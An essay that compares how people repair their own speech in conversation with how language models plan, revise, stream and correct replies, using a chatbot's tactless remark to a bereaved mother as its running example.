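# Can revising a draft replace thinking ahead? Self-repair in human conversation and in language models

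## The question and the terms it needs

Self-repair is how speakers deal with problems in their own speech. They break off in the middle of a word, swap one phrase for another, or come back later to say that they meant something else. They also plan some of what they say and catch some slips before anyone hears them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do similar things. Some plan before they answer, some discard words while writing, and some criticise and rewrite a finished draft. The question is how far revision can replace thinking ahead, and how much of the harm from a mistake is already done once someone has read it.

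### A reply to a bereaved parent

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her son died at three weeks old and that she cannot face going back to work. The model begins its reply with condolences, then generates the sentence "You can have another baby."

In one version of the story, software between the model and the user deletes that sentence before it reaches her, and she reads only the condolences. In another, the system stops the sentence while it is appearing on her screen, so she reads "You can have another" and then a new sentence about something else. In the last version, she reads the whole sentence, followed by an apology.

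*Consoling the Bereaved* (Calderwood and Alberton, 2022) reports that people do say this to bereaved parents, based on interviews with 20 parents and 11 service providers in Windsor, Ontario. All the interviewees mentioned "stupid" or "insensitive" comments as unhelpful, though the parents recognised that the speakers meant well. The sample is small and comes from one city, but *Support needs, support use and perceived helpfulness of support*, a survey of people bereaved during the COVID-19 pandemic, records similar complaints about platitudes and unsolicited advice. Respondents were also hurt when friends avoided the subject because they did not know what to say. So a speaker who thinks ahead and decides to keep quiet may still cause hurt.

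Language models also produce minimising replies, though the evidence for the cruder sort comes from small models. *Incongruent Positivity* (2025) describes LLaMA and Mistral models fine-tuned (trained further) for supportive conversation. In one set of replies to people with severe concerns, an automatic classifier found minimising language in about 53% of the LLaMA model's output.

Stronger models make subtler mistakes. In a transcript from *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), the user writes as a father three months after losing a baby. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answers warmly, then asks how he and his partner are doing with each other. The question contains no callous phrase for a filter to catch, but it makes him feel that he is supposed to talk about supporting her, when he had wanted someone to say that he had lost the child too.

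### How a model writes, and when the user sees it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around it picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability of a text of $L$ tokens:

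$$P(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}P(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, which in a chat includes the user's message. To use invented numbers, if the model has a 0.02 chance of getting as far as "You can have another" and a 0.5 chance of then producing "baby", the chance of the tactless sentence is 0.01. In the other half of the cases that reach "another", the sentence continues differently, perhaps with "talk with the hospital about what happened", which might be a kind suggestion. Once the model samples "baby", that word is part of the input for every later token, and the next sentence may well build on it.

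*Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) concludes that ordinary decoding never revisits a token, so the model cannot correct an early mistake in light of later evidence. This is true if correcting means overwriting, but the model can still append a correction, such as a statement ten tokens later that its last remark was thoughtless. An added mechanism can also delete recent tokens and have the model continue from an earlier point, a method called backtracking.

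A diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks and fills in many at a time over several passes, rather than working strictly from left to right. The decoder in *Don't Commit Alone* (2026) can overwrite a word it has already filled in if confidence in a different candidate becomes high enough, but it works through the reply in blocks and never edits a completed block. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still describes token-by-token generation as the dominant approach.

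Ordinary generation takes one run of the model after another, so a long reply takes a noticeable time, which is why developers use streaming. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming responses*, the company's servers by default generate the whole reply before sending it. With streaming on, the developer receives the reply in small chunks while the model is still producing the rest. In the guide's example, a joke about scientists and atoms arrives in twelve pieces, most of them a single word, so a program can print the question before the model has generated the punchline. OpenAI warns that partial text may be harder to moderate, as the fragment "You can have another" illustrates.

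Generating a word and showing it to someone are therefore separate events, so they need separate terms. A draft is text that the model has generated and the system can still change. Release is the moment when words or actions reach a listener, a reader or an outside system, such as a mail server when the model sends an email. If the system sends a reply in one piece, the whole reply remains a draft until the model has generated the last token. If the system streams the reply, it can release a word before the model has finished the sentence.

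Forethought means planning or checking a response before releasing any of it. Many current models do some of this planning and checking in private reasoning, which is text they generate before the answer. Revision means changing or correcting words that already exist, whether or not anyone has read them. Before release, revision can replace text without the reader seeing the original. After release, the system may delete a sentence from the screen or add a correction, but the reader has already seen the sentence.

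The two definitions overlap. A system that writes a full draft, checks it and rewrites it before sending anything has both revised and exercised forethought. The reader cannot tell the result from a reply that came out right the first time. The dispute is over whether a system can write its first draft without planning and rely on revision to fix the problems.

Conversation analysts, who study recorded talk, use "trouble" for a problem in speaking, hearing or understanding, and "repair" for any practice that deals with one, whether or not anyone made an error. The trouble source is the stretch of talk that the repair addresses, which in the bereavement case is five words long.

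### Appropriate, true and harmless

The sentence about another baby is inappropriate, even though it may well be true and breaks no ordinary safety rule, since it contains no abuse or dangerous instructions.

Two replies in *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow written rules for their behaviour, show the difference. Both answer a user whose father died last year and whose friends seem tired of hearing about it. The reply marked "Bad" says that the friends probably are tired of it, that journaling can help, and that people either keep dwelling on a loss or move on. The remark about the friends could easily be true, and the "Good" reply also suggests journaling. But the "Good" reply opens with sympathy and treats lingering grief as natural before making quite a few suggestions, including a support group, a therapist and planting a tree. Even this reply would not suit everyone,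 since Calderwood and Alberton's interviewees counted advice among the things that did not help.

Developers make a similar distinction. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a summary of the company's rules for its models, puts the "warm, empathetic, and helpful" default style under a different heading from the rules against facilitating harm. But a tactless sentence can do harm even if it is "harmless" by the standards of a safety policy. Calderwood and Alberton cite earlier research in which bereaved people reported long-lasting negative effects from insensitive words.

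Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of appropriateness in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They define it by its function, which is to guide people by prescribing or forbidding certain conduct, dress and speech. It depends on the situation, people's roles and their culture. It is arbitrary in that a community could have settled on something else. It can change quickly, and people maintain it by sanctioning, which means expressing approval or disapproval. The situation includes the listener's state of mind. In their example, a difficult topic may be inappropriate with someone who is sad, frightened or in pain.

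Following the political scientists March and Olsen, Leibo and colleagues model a decision as the answer to three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do in such a situation? Roles therefore matter a great deal. A sister who had lost a child herself could perhaps talk to the woman about another pregnancy, but a chatbot the woman has never used before could not.

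Leibo and colleagues hold that people usually act appropriately without deliberating, which complicates any contrast between forethought and revision. In their example, two colleagues chatting on their way to class start sentences without knowing how they will end, and the junior one never brings up his pending promotion. Leibo and colleagues allow that he may keep suppressing the thought or that it may never come to mind, in which case he needs neither forethought nor repair. They expect effortful thinking about other minds to help mainly in unfamiliar, complex and high-stakes situations, and a message from a newly bereaved stranger looks like one of those.

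Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, offer a rival standard. They begin with the purpose of the conversation, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of an exchange requires. They also argue that the test depends on the kind of utterance. An assertion should be true, and advice should serve an end the listener has reason to pursue. Truth in this sense is the wrong test for an apology or thanks. "You can have another baby" has the grammar of an assertion and might pass if judged as one, but it fails to give the comfort the speaker intends.

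The two accounts differ in how they treat custom. Leibo and colleagues tie appropriateness to what a community actually approves and punishes, and they accept that it need not be morally good, since people once considered slavery appropriate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that rules of civility may reflect hierarchy more than real respect, and they would hold chatbots to the conventions that express respect, tolerance and consideration.

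Sympathy cards illustrate the disagreement. Calderwood and Alberton examined 170 Hallmark cards and found that none contained the word "death" or "died", and that only six instances of wording acknowledged that grief takes a long time. One card offered a prayer that the pain would be "short-lived", which is similar to the remarks about getting over it that parents found hurtful. Calderwood and Alberton suspect that cards encourage such remarks, but they did not test this. Wording that people routinely buy and send is customary, but it can still fail if the purpose is to console a particular parent.

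Leibo and colleagues do have an answer. In their theory, appropriateness among friends and family depends on the history of the people involved, and a parent's anger is itself a sanction. But a chatbot often has no such history. The purpose-based standard seems the better guide here, since it focuses on the person the words are meant to console. The sentence about another baby fails both standards, so the argument about revision doesn't depend on choosing between them.

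### The argument

The claim under test is that revision can replace forethought in producing an appropriate response. For any given response, it can do so only if:

1. someone or something notices the trouble; and
2. the revision removes the trouble without spoiling what was right; and either
3. this happens before release; or
4. a later correction cancels what the words did.

Revision replaces forethought only if conditions 1 and 2 both hold and at least one of conditions 3 and 4 holds. An objector can defeat the claim for a particular response by showing that nobody noticed the trouble, or that the revision failed or did damage of its own. An objector who shows that the revision came too late must also show that the later correction left some of the effect in place.

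Shortfalls in the first two conditions compound. If a checker notices 90 of every 100 tactless sentences and the reviser fixes 90% of those, 19 tactless sentences remain, not counting any good sentences the process ruins.

A rule that deletes every mention of another baby would rescue the reply to the grieving mother, but it would ruin the reply to a woman who asks whether she could safely become pregnant again after a loss. "You can have another baby" may be what she hopes to read. The philosopher Joshua May, interviewed by UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news service, distinguishes moral performance (producing appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of the relevant considerations). The four conditions concern performance. A crude rule could satisfy them in one conversation and break the second condition in the next, because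 it depends only on the phrase and not on why the phrase was wrong.

Forethought can also fail. The friends and relatives in Calderwood and Alberton's interviews were trying to help, and some had presumably thought about what to say. To be fair, we should compare revision with the planning a speaker or model would actually have done, including any mistakes in it.

Different conditions matter most in each of the three versions of the reply. If the system deletes the sentence in time, the third condition holds, and the outcome depends only on whether the system notices the trouble and repairs it cleanly. If the system cuts the sentence off halfway, the third condition holds for "baby" but fails for the four words before it. Whether those four words do any damage depends on whether the woman completes the sentence herself.

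In the version with the apology, the third condition fails for the whole sentence, so the case depends on the fourth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are wary of models apologizing at all, because an apology purports to express a state of mind and a model may have none. Their doubt is about what kind of act the model has performed. Whether the woman still remembers the sentence after reading the apology is a separate question, because she might remember it even if she sincerely accepts the apology.

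## How people repair what they have said in conversation

In face-to-face conversation, listeners hear most words as the speaker produces them, much as a language model's streamed reply appears on screen in pieces. Speakers monitor their inner speech and stop some words before saying them, but they cannot delete words that a listener has already heard. Conversation therefore shows how people manage when most of the revisions others can observe come after they have spoken.

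The standard account is *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977). It is based on a large collection of audio tapes, and a smaller one of video tapes, of naturally occurring talk. The transcripts mark where speakers cut themselves off and give the length of silences in tenths of a second. In about 1971, Sacks and Schegloff had sketched the same idea in two pages, where they wrote that "All talk is repairable." *The Local Repair System in Conversation* (Sacks and Schegloff, 2025) presents that sketch.

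### Repair and correction

Schegloff and colleagues preferred the word "repair" to "correction" because many of the repairs they found did not replace a mistake. Sometimes the speaker replaces nothing, as when Olive, searching for a surname, says "Mary uh", pauses, asks "oh what was it" and finally says "Thompson". Speakers also change words that were not wrong. Ken replaces "bell" with "doorbell", though "bell" was adequate, when he says that "ten minutes later the bell r- the doorbell rang" (the hyphen marks where he breaks off).

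People also leave some errors unrepaired. An Avon saleswoman says of her perfumes, "which is the newest fragrances", and neither she nor her customer corrects the grammar. Sacks and Schegloff concluded that error and repair are organised independently, so researchers can study repair without a theory of error.

A count of repairs does not show what share of their mistakes people catch, which makes it hard to judge how well they revise. People sometimes repair talk that contained no mistake, and they leave some mistakes unrepaired. A tactless remark that nobody comments on may look like any other remark on the transcript.

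Schegloff and colleagues also separate starting a repair from completing it, because one person may do the first and someone else the second. "Self" is whoever produced the trouble source, and "other" is anyone else in the conversation. A repair that the speaker starts is self-initiated, and a repair that a listener starts is other-initiated. All four combinations occur in their transcripts:

| Who starts the repair | Who completes it | Example |
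|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | Someone mentions people who were "gone this year", then adds "I mean this quarter" |
| Speaker | Listener | Someone cannot think of Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan" |
| Listener | Speaker | Dan confirms that Al is here today, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan replies "Well he was" |
| Listener | Listener | Someone describes a group "playing around" in a gym, and the listener offers "fooling around" |

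Repairs can also fail, whether the speaker or the listener starts them. In one example, a speaker trying to ask about some records restarts several times, swears and says, "I'm having the worst trouble talking." Schegloff and colleagues report that the vast majority of repairs succeed quickly. They count a repair as successful if the conversation gets past the obstacle, such as when the speaker finds the name they were looking for or the listener learns which person the speaker meant. They did not measure whether anyone was still annoyed or hurt.

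### Four places to start

Speakers and listeners start nearly all repairs in one of four places, which Schegloff and colleagues define by their distance from the trouble source (the talk being repaired). A turn is one person's stretch of talk before someone else takes over.

The earliest place a speaker can make a repair is inside the turn that contains the trouble. For example, Naomi asks, "But could we- could I stay up?" The cut-off signals to listeners that a repair may be coming. She then says "could I", which both identifies the problem and fixes it before anyone else speaks.

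The next chance for repair is what conversation analysts call the transition space, the brief moment when the turn could be over but nobody else has started speaking. For example, a speaker predicts that more people will come to an event because "they won't feel obligated to sell", and then corrects "sell" by adding "to buy".

The listener then has a chance to question what was said. A teenager in group therapy says, "the first time they stopped me from selling cigarettes was this morning." After a second of silence, someone asks, "From selling cigarettes?" and the teenager answers, "From buying cigarettes."

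The last of the four places is the original speaker's next turn. For example, Hannah says that a man is going to "make his own paintings", and Bea says "Mm hm". Hannah then corrects herself: "or I mean his own frames".

Repairs become rarer with each turn. *The Relevance of Repair to Syntax-for-Conversation* (Schegloff, 1979) explains why speakers start so many of them mid-sentence. The answer to a question or an invitation belongs in the next turn. If the listener has to use that turn to ask "What?", the answer is delayed and may get lost. Listeners tend to start speaking where a sentence could be complete, so a speaker who wants to be sure of repairing something in time has to begin before the sentence ends. Speakers interrupt their own sentences to keep the next turn free for a reply. On this account, they hurry because the listener's turn is approaching, whether or not the wrong word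 would do any harm.

People repair the same kinds of trouble in all four places. Schegloff and colleagues show this for wrong words, references to people and confusion over who should speak next, with examples from each place. The argument about preference depends on this, because if speakers and listeners dealt with different kinds of problem, it would make little sense to say that conversation favours one of them over the other.

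### Why the speaker usually makes the correction

Schegloff and colleagues use "preference" as a technical term for a pattern in how people put turns and sequences together, in which the dispreferred option tends to come late, after some preliminary, or in disguise. They say the term does not refer to what the participants want.

People correct themselves more often than others correct them. The 1977 paper gives no percentages, but Goddard and Gillespie (2025), in *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, cite later studies in which speakers completed the repair themselves in 16–24% of utterances and someone else completed it in 3–6%.

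The imbalance alone would not establish a preference, because the speaker gets two chances to make a repair before the listener gets one, and usually makes the repair then. Even listeners who loved correcting people would find most errors already corrected. Better evidence comes from what listeners do when the speaker has missed both chances.

Listeners wait before they question a speaker's mistake. In one recorded game of water tag, Steven has to count to ten and says "eleven" instead of "seven." Susan lets him reach ten before she asks, "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" He repeats the mistake. When Nancy asks "Eleven?", he says, "Seven, eight, nine, ten," and Susan tells him, "That's better."

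Speakers generally keep the gaps between turns short, and the next speaker quite often starts slightly early. But listeners who are about to start a repair rarely overlap the speaker and often pause first. Sometimes the speaker corrects the mistake during that pause. For example, one speaker says that a store has terra cotta floors, stops, and then says, "Not terra cotta. Terrazzo."

A pause alone is weak evidence that a listener is leaving room for the speaker to correct an error, since a listener who has misheard something may just need time to work it out. Jefferson (2007), in *Preliminary notes on abdicated other-correction*, gives an example from her own family. Her grandmother Clara, riding in a car driven by Jefferson's mother, Bess, says, "I thought you weren't going to stop at that green light." After a pause Clara says, "I mean red light," and Bess replies, "Red light. That's right."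 Jefferson points out that Bess may have been silently fuming about the criticism of her driving, although her reply makes it look as if she had been patiently leaving room for the correction.

The questions listeners ask when they do speak are more convincing evidence. They ask "Huh?" or "Who?", or repeat part of the sentence, as in "All the what?" Listeners use these questions to locate the trouble and leave the speaker to fix it, even when they know the answer. When Ken refers to "that waiter over there", Al asks, "Wait-er?" Ken says, "Waitress, sorry," and Al replies, "That's better." Al evidently knew the right word and could have said it just as quickly.

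Listeners sometimes correct a speaker outright, but they tend to soften the correction. When Ben tells the others to listen to the pigeons, Bill mistakenly says, "Quail, I think." Other corrections come as jokes, or as questions beginning "You mean". Blunt corrections mostly follow an invitation, such as a guess that the first speaker can accept or reject. Bill's suggestion is such a guess, so Ben, after listening for a moment, can tell him flatly that it is a pigeon.

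Schegloff and colleagues' explanation for why listeners tend not to correct speakers does not depend on politeness. Someone who understands a sentence well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to answer it, and is expected to answer. A listener who corrects it instead puts off answering, and the speaker may take this as disagreement.

Schegloff and colleagues allow one apparent exception, which is that parents seem to correct children more freely. The same may be true of anyone still learning to do something. They base this on passing observation and a small amount of recorded talk, so it is more a suggestion than a finding. They see such correction as a temporary way of dealing with people who cannot yet monitor and correct themselves.

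This arrangement relies on the speaker noticing the problem or a listener being willing to point it out. Jefferson's 2007 paper is about listeners who could have pointed out a problem but let it pass. On the telephone, Claire tells Sara that Sara has a class on "Tuesdays and Wednesdays and Friday". Sara is in a position to know that the last day is wrong, since it is her class, but she says "Mm hm". Claire corrects it to Thursday, and Sara says "Mm hm" again.

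Jefferson suggests that by repeating her response Sara may be playing down the error and her own failure to mention it. Jefferson has only three such cases, and she calls the work preliminary in its title. Still, Sara says "Mm hm" to both the wrong day and the right one, so Claire could not have told from that response that anything was wrong. Similarly, the bereaved mother might say "thank you" when told that she can have another baby, and the speaker would not learn from her reply that anything was wrong with the remark. The parents whom Calderwood and Alberton interviewed recognised that people meant well, which is one reason to let such a remark pass.

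### How often listeners ask for repair

Listeners hold back from correcting people, but they often ask for repair. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) is based on video of informal conversation among families and friends in 12 languages from 8 language families. The languages included English, Mandarin, Argentine Sign Language, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Yélî Dnye, a language of Island Melanesia with no known relatives. The researchers collected about four hours for each language, taking ten-minute segments from as many different interactions as they could.

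Other-initiated repair occurred 2,053 times in 48.5 hours of conversation, or about once every 1.4 minutes. Among independent sequences, which exclude repeated attempts to fix the same problem, 95% began within 4.13 minutes of the previous one.

The same three kinds of question appeared in every language studied, and on average they accounted for 92% of the cases in a language. An open request, such as "Huh?", leaves the speaker to work out what the trouble was. A restricted request, such as "Who?", identifies the part that was unclear. A restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", gives an interpretation that the speaker only has to confirm.

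Dingemanse and colleagues found that listeners choose the most specific repair request they can manage. In their model, the probability of an open request such as "Huh?" was 39% in ordinary conditions, 78% if there had been noise during the turn that needed repair, and 76% if the listener had been busy with something else. An open request is the easiest for the listener to make, but it typically makes the speaker repeat everything. Listeners usually made a more specific request when they could, which Dingemanse and colleagues describe as an element of altruism. Repair also disrupts the conversation little, since the request and the fix together were on average no longer than the turn they repaired.

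So people can rely on repair for a lot of ordinary trouble. A speaker who leaves out a name can count on a friend to ask "Who?", which takes only a second or two. Schegloff and colleagues' account of such questions is mainly about problems with hearing and understanding. But the bereaved mother hears "You can have another baby" clearly, and it hurts because she understands it.

She could still ask "Another baby?" in a tone that makes the speaker think again. Schegloff and colleagues note that people regularly use such questions to lead up to disagreement, and that speakers understand them that way. But she would have to be willing to object, however indirectly. Dingemanse and colleagues recorded people among family and friends, where asking is presumably easier than with an official or a stranger. Their count also excludes any trouble that the listener kept quiet about.

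Repairs can go unfinished when the other person has less reason to answer, as in online written discussion. Goddard and Gillespie sampled 3,750 posts and their comments from 25 Reddit communities. About 58% of these discussions contained at least one repair started by someone other than the author of the trouble source. But 44.8% of the attempts got no reply, so nobody completed the repair. Threads were short, averaging 3.6 turns, and participants were often strangers under little pressure to respond.

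Writers can edit a message before posting it, which is the written equivalent of repairing a sentence midway. Goddard and Gillespie classify this as self-repair. Unlike speakers, writers can remove the trouble source before other users see it. The unanswered questions suggest that they need to do so, because in this setting they cannot count on anyone to clear up the problem later.

### When the reply reveals a misunderstanding

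Sometimes neither person notices any trouble until the listener has replied. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, describes how people deal with this, starting from the idea that a reply shows how its speaker understood the previous turn. Someone who answers "How are you?" with "Fine" has treated it as complete, as a question, and as calling for a brief answer rather than a long story. If the reply shows a misunderstanding, the original speaker can notice and correct it.

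In one of his examples, the press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. The engineer begins pointing and says, "Most of them. This, this." She says, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads." He says "Oh" and, after some delay, starts again with "Broadway".

Her question was the first position in the sequence, his mistaken answer was the second, and her repair was the third, so Schegloff calls this third-position repair. He calls Hannah's change from "paintings" to "frames" third-turn repair, because Bea's "Mm hm" had not revealed any misunderstanding and Hannah was only late in fixing her own word.

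Third-position repairs have up to four parts, which nearly always come in the same order. The speaker opens with a word such as "no" or "oh". If the other person has apologised or made an excuse, the speaker then accepts it. Next, the speaker rejects the misunderstanding, often with "I don't mean". Finally, the speaker gives the intended meaning, usually after "I mean". They may repeat the original more clearly, reword it, contrast it with the misunderstanding, give examples or explain it.

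A call between Bonnie and Jim has three of the parts. Bonnie has invited Jim to a New Year's Eve party at the last minute, and he will not commit. She complains that people keep saying "maybe", and he apologises. She replies, "No, that's okay, I mean y'know I can understand," adding that the party was a late idea. Her "No" begins the repair and does not reject his apology. She accepts the apology with "that's okay", even though she is about to explain that she had not been blaming him.

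Speakers don't always repair a misunderstanding immediately. A fire dispatcher asks a caller for the house number, and the caller replies that there is no phone. The dispatcher says "Sir?" and the caller repeats that there is no phone at all. The dispatcher then says, "No I mean the uh house number," and gets the answer, 3801. The dispatcher's first attempt at repair treated the problem as one of hearing. It was clear only after the second reply that the caller had misunderstood the question.

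Schegloff describes third position as the last systematically provided opportunity to catch a breakdown in shared understanding. Few problems are left by then, because speakers have had the chance to fix their own words and listeners have had the chance to query them. Fewer still remain by fourth position, where the listener realises that an earlier answer rested on a misunderstanding. In one example, a civil defence director phones a truck-yard manager called Phil, greets him by name and asks whether there have been any requests for trucks. The manager's son, who is also called Phil, has answered the phone, and he says "Oh you want my daddy" when he realises the question is meant for his father.

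Schegloff had only a few fourth-position cases and advised caution about them. Later work also describes exceptions to the usual positions. The 2018 review *Repair* notes that listeners sometimes start repairs after the next turn, and Ekberg's *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* examines a rare case in which people returned to a problem after passing all the usual places to repair it. Third position is therefore usually the last chance for repair, though people occasionally make repairs later.

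This kind of repair works poorly for the remark about another baby, for two reasons. First, the speaker needs a reply that shows what went wrong, and a polite "thank you" does not. Second, this repair is suited to correcting misunderstandings. "I didn't mean that you could replace him" works well if the mother took the remark that way and the speaker meant something else. If she understood exactly what the speaker meant, there is no misunderstanding to correct.

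When a speaker corrects how a listener took a remark, the words alone may not show whether the listener had misunderstood it. In one exchange, Ava asks Bee whether she got a parking place that morning. Bee takes the question seriously and asks where, and Ava tells her, "I was just kidding you." Schegloff calls this a "claimable misunderstanding". Ava's reply changes how Bee is to take the question, whether or not Ava meant it as a joke when she asked it. A speaker could use the same method to back away from a remark that the listener had understood correctly.

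### What remains after the repair

The people in these recordings treat a repair as adequate if the speaker makes it promptly, the listener can tell that it is a repair, and the listener then lets the conversation continue. The listener may accept the repair by saying "Yeah" or "Oh", or by giving a new answer. A repair can be adequate even though the speaker cannot remove the original words and the listener may still remember them.

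Speakers often make their repairs obvious by stopping in the middle of a word and saying "uh" or "I mean" before continuing. Jefferson (1974) argues in *Error correction as an interactional resource* that this can be useful to them. She describes how speakers can use "uh" to show that they are correcting an error they nearly made, and argues that listeners have systematic ways of working out what the error would have been.

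Some of these errors are grammatical. Others, which Jefferson calls interactional errors, are failures to speak appropriately to a particular person or in a particular situation. The sentence about another baby is an interactional error. Speakers can also use the correction to suggest a different view of who they are and how they stand towards the listener. In a hypothetical case, a driver in court might refer to "the co-, uh, officer". The judge hears the respectful word, but also hears that "cop" came to mind first. The driver may be embarrassed by this, or may want the judge to know how he normally talks. If he had chosen "officer" before speaking, the judge would not have learned that he first thought of "cop".

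A half-finished trouble source can therefore carry much of the meaning of a finished one. Someone who says "You can have another-, uh, take all the time you need" has avoided the word "baby", but the mother may well supply it. Jefferson argues that listeners can recover the missing word, but some may not, and the fragment may hurt less than the full sentence would have.

Speakers make most of the repairs in these transcripts after they have said the original words aloud, so the repairs can work only if the later words cancel the effect of the earlier ones. Conversation analysts can show that listeners accept such repairs and carry on, but they study what people do and do not usually ask listeners afterwards how they felt. A listener can accept a repair out of kindness, or to avoid the trouble of objecting, and still mind what the speaker said.

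The talk itself also suggests that replaced words continue to matter. In a 1979 paper, Schegloff warns against thinking that speakers edit words out, since a replacement cannot remove every trace of what came before. In one of his examples, a student starts to ask when a friend's class is, breaks off, and instead asks whether she has only one course. The friend replies "Monday and Wednesday", which answers the question the student dropped.

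In another, Mark has phoned Bob to complain that he was not invited to a party Bob is helping to plan. Near the end of the call, Bob offers "a thousand pardons" for "your- the oversight". Schegloff infers that Bob was about to use a different word after "your" and decided against it. Mark responds to the word Bob held back. He starts to say what he didn't feel he was, but can't find the word. Bob immediately suggests "Rebuffed?", and Mark assures him that he didn't feel rebuffed.

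## Planning and checking before words are released

When Bob said "your- the oversight", he seems to have dropped a word before Mark could hear it. Conversation analysts can only infer such words from the traces they leave. Psychologists who study speech production have tried to find out how people catch words before the listener hears them, how often they succeed and how much time they have. A repair is covert if the speaker makes it before the listener hears the trouble source, and overt if it comes afterwards.

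### How people listen to themselves

Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, proposed the account that later researchers have tested and debated. A speaker first decides on a message to convey, then finds words for it and puts them in order. The result is inner speech, the silent version of a phrase just before the speaker says it. Speakers can attend to the message and to their inner speech, but not to the steps in between.

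Levelt suggested that people check their own speech, both inner and audible, with the same system they use to understand other people. A monitor compares the words with what the speaker meant and with general standards such as grammar and loudness. If something doesn't match, the speaker becomes aware of it and can stop and start again.

Levelt preferred this theory for two main reasons. People can already spot errors in what others say, so a separate detector for their own errors would be redundant. They also seem to be more aware of the results of mental processes than of the processes themselves. He acknowledged that the evidence was incomplete.

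Some later evidence counts against him. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020) describes a woman who could hear but had lost nearly all ability to understand speech and other sounds. She still corrected many of her own mispronunciations, which is hard to explain if people find errors by understanding what they hear. Other patients notice errors in someone else's speech but miss their own. Gauvin and Hartsuiker prefer a theory in which several candidate words compete during speech production, and close competition signals a possible error.

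The same woman ignored her errors of meaning. So a person can check how words sound without checking what they mean, and someone good at catching slips of the tongue may not be good at catching a bad idea.

Levelt's data came from 53 Dutch-speaking adults. Each described 53 patterns of coloured dots so that a listener could draw them from a recording. In 2,809 descriptions they made 959 repairs, about one for every three.

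Because Levelt knew the correct colours, he could also count the mistakes that speakers didn't repair, which is rarely possible with transcripts of ordinary conversation. Speakers corrected 218 of the 472 wrong colour names, or 46%. They corrected about 15% of those in the middle of a phrase and 57% of those at the end.

According to Nooteboom and Quené's *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors*, Levelt proposed that speakers are still busy planning the message early in a phrase and have more attention left for checking later. If he was right, planning and checking compete for the same limited attention, and a speaker working hard on what to say next will miss more errors in the current words.

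Other collections give higher rates. Gauvin and Hartsuiker cite reanalyses of Meringer's classic collection of slips, in which speakers corrected 70–80% of sound errors and 50–63% of wrong words. But Meringer wrote down what he heard from memory, and he may have remembered corrected slips better than uncorrected ones. Even in his collection, speakers left more than a third of wrong words uncorrected.

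### Wrong words and unsuitable words

Levelt sorted the repairs by the question that the speaker seemed to be asking. The examples are translations from Dutch.

| The speaker's question | Number of repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Do I want to say this now? | 10 (1%) | "We go straight on or... We come in via red" |
| Do I want to say it this way? | 290 (30%) | "a blue spot, a blue disc" |
| Am I making an error? | 399 (42%) | "Straight on red, or sorry, straight on black" |
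| Unclear, because the words do not change | 236 (25%) | "Then right, uh, grey" |

The other 24 were too confused to classify.

Levelt called the 236 unclear cases covert repairs because he assumed the speaker had noticed a problem before saying it. The listener hears the "uh" or a repeated word, but nobody can tell from the recording what the speaker avoided, or whether there was anything to avoid. Levelt allowed that some could be false alarms.

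The second row contains what Levelt called appropriateness repairs. The speaker who changed "spot" to "disc" was being more precise rather than correcting a mistake, since a blue disc is also a blue spot. Of these repairs, 129 moved to a more suitable level of precision, 46 cleared up an ambiguity, and 47 made the wording consistent with earlier terms. Levelt could not decide whether the remaining 68 were for precision or consistency.

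Levelt's appropriateness repairs show that people check whether correct words suit the context, but they don't show how well people judge whether a true sentence will upset the listener. Levelt mentioned the social situation as something a speaker might take into account, but his speakers were describing coloured dots to a tape recorder and had little chance to upset anyone.

Speakers also stopped at different points in the two kinds of repair. In 23% of error repairs, they cut off the wrong word before finishing it ("to the ye-, to the orange node"). In appropriateness repairs, they cut off the unsuitable word only 7% of the time. Levelt thought this was because breaking off a word signals to the listener that the word is wrong, which would be misleading if the word is correct and only needs qualifying.

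Speakers also finished 77% of the words that were plainly wrong, which seemed to conflict with Levelt's general rule that people stop as soon as they notice trouble. To keep the rule, he had to suppose that people usually notice a wrong word only after they have finished saying it.

Brédart (1991), in *Word interruption in self-repairing*, tested this with a new collection of 1,225 repairs. A long word gives the speaker more time to notice the mistake before the word ends. If people finish wrong words because they notice the mistake too late, they should cut off long ones more often than short ones. Length should matter less for words that are merely unsuitable, because the speaker has a reason to finish them anyway. Brédart confirmed both predictions.

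Neither researcher studied tactless remarks, but the finding may apply to them. "Baby" is the correct word for what the speaker means. If speakers also tend to finish correct words when those words are hurtful, someone who begins to regret the sentence halfway through "baby" will probably finish the word. Gauvin and Hartsuiker also cite evidence that speakers sometimes delay stopping until they have a replacement ready, and someone who has run out of comforting things to say may not have one.

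### Taboo words that people almost say

The best-known evidence that people suppress socially unsuitable words before speaking comes from experiments by Michael Motley, Bernard Baars and colleagues in the 1970s and 1980s. They induced spoonerisms, slips in which the first sounds of two words change places.

Participants silently read pairs of words on a screen. Several pairs in a row share a pattern of first sounds, such as "barred dorm" and "bought dog". Then a target pair with the opposite pattern appears, such as "darn bore", and participants have to say it aloud when they get a signal. Some say "barn door" instead. According to Language Log's *Freudian slip of the week*, participants make such slips on about 10–15% of target pairs.

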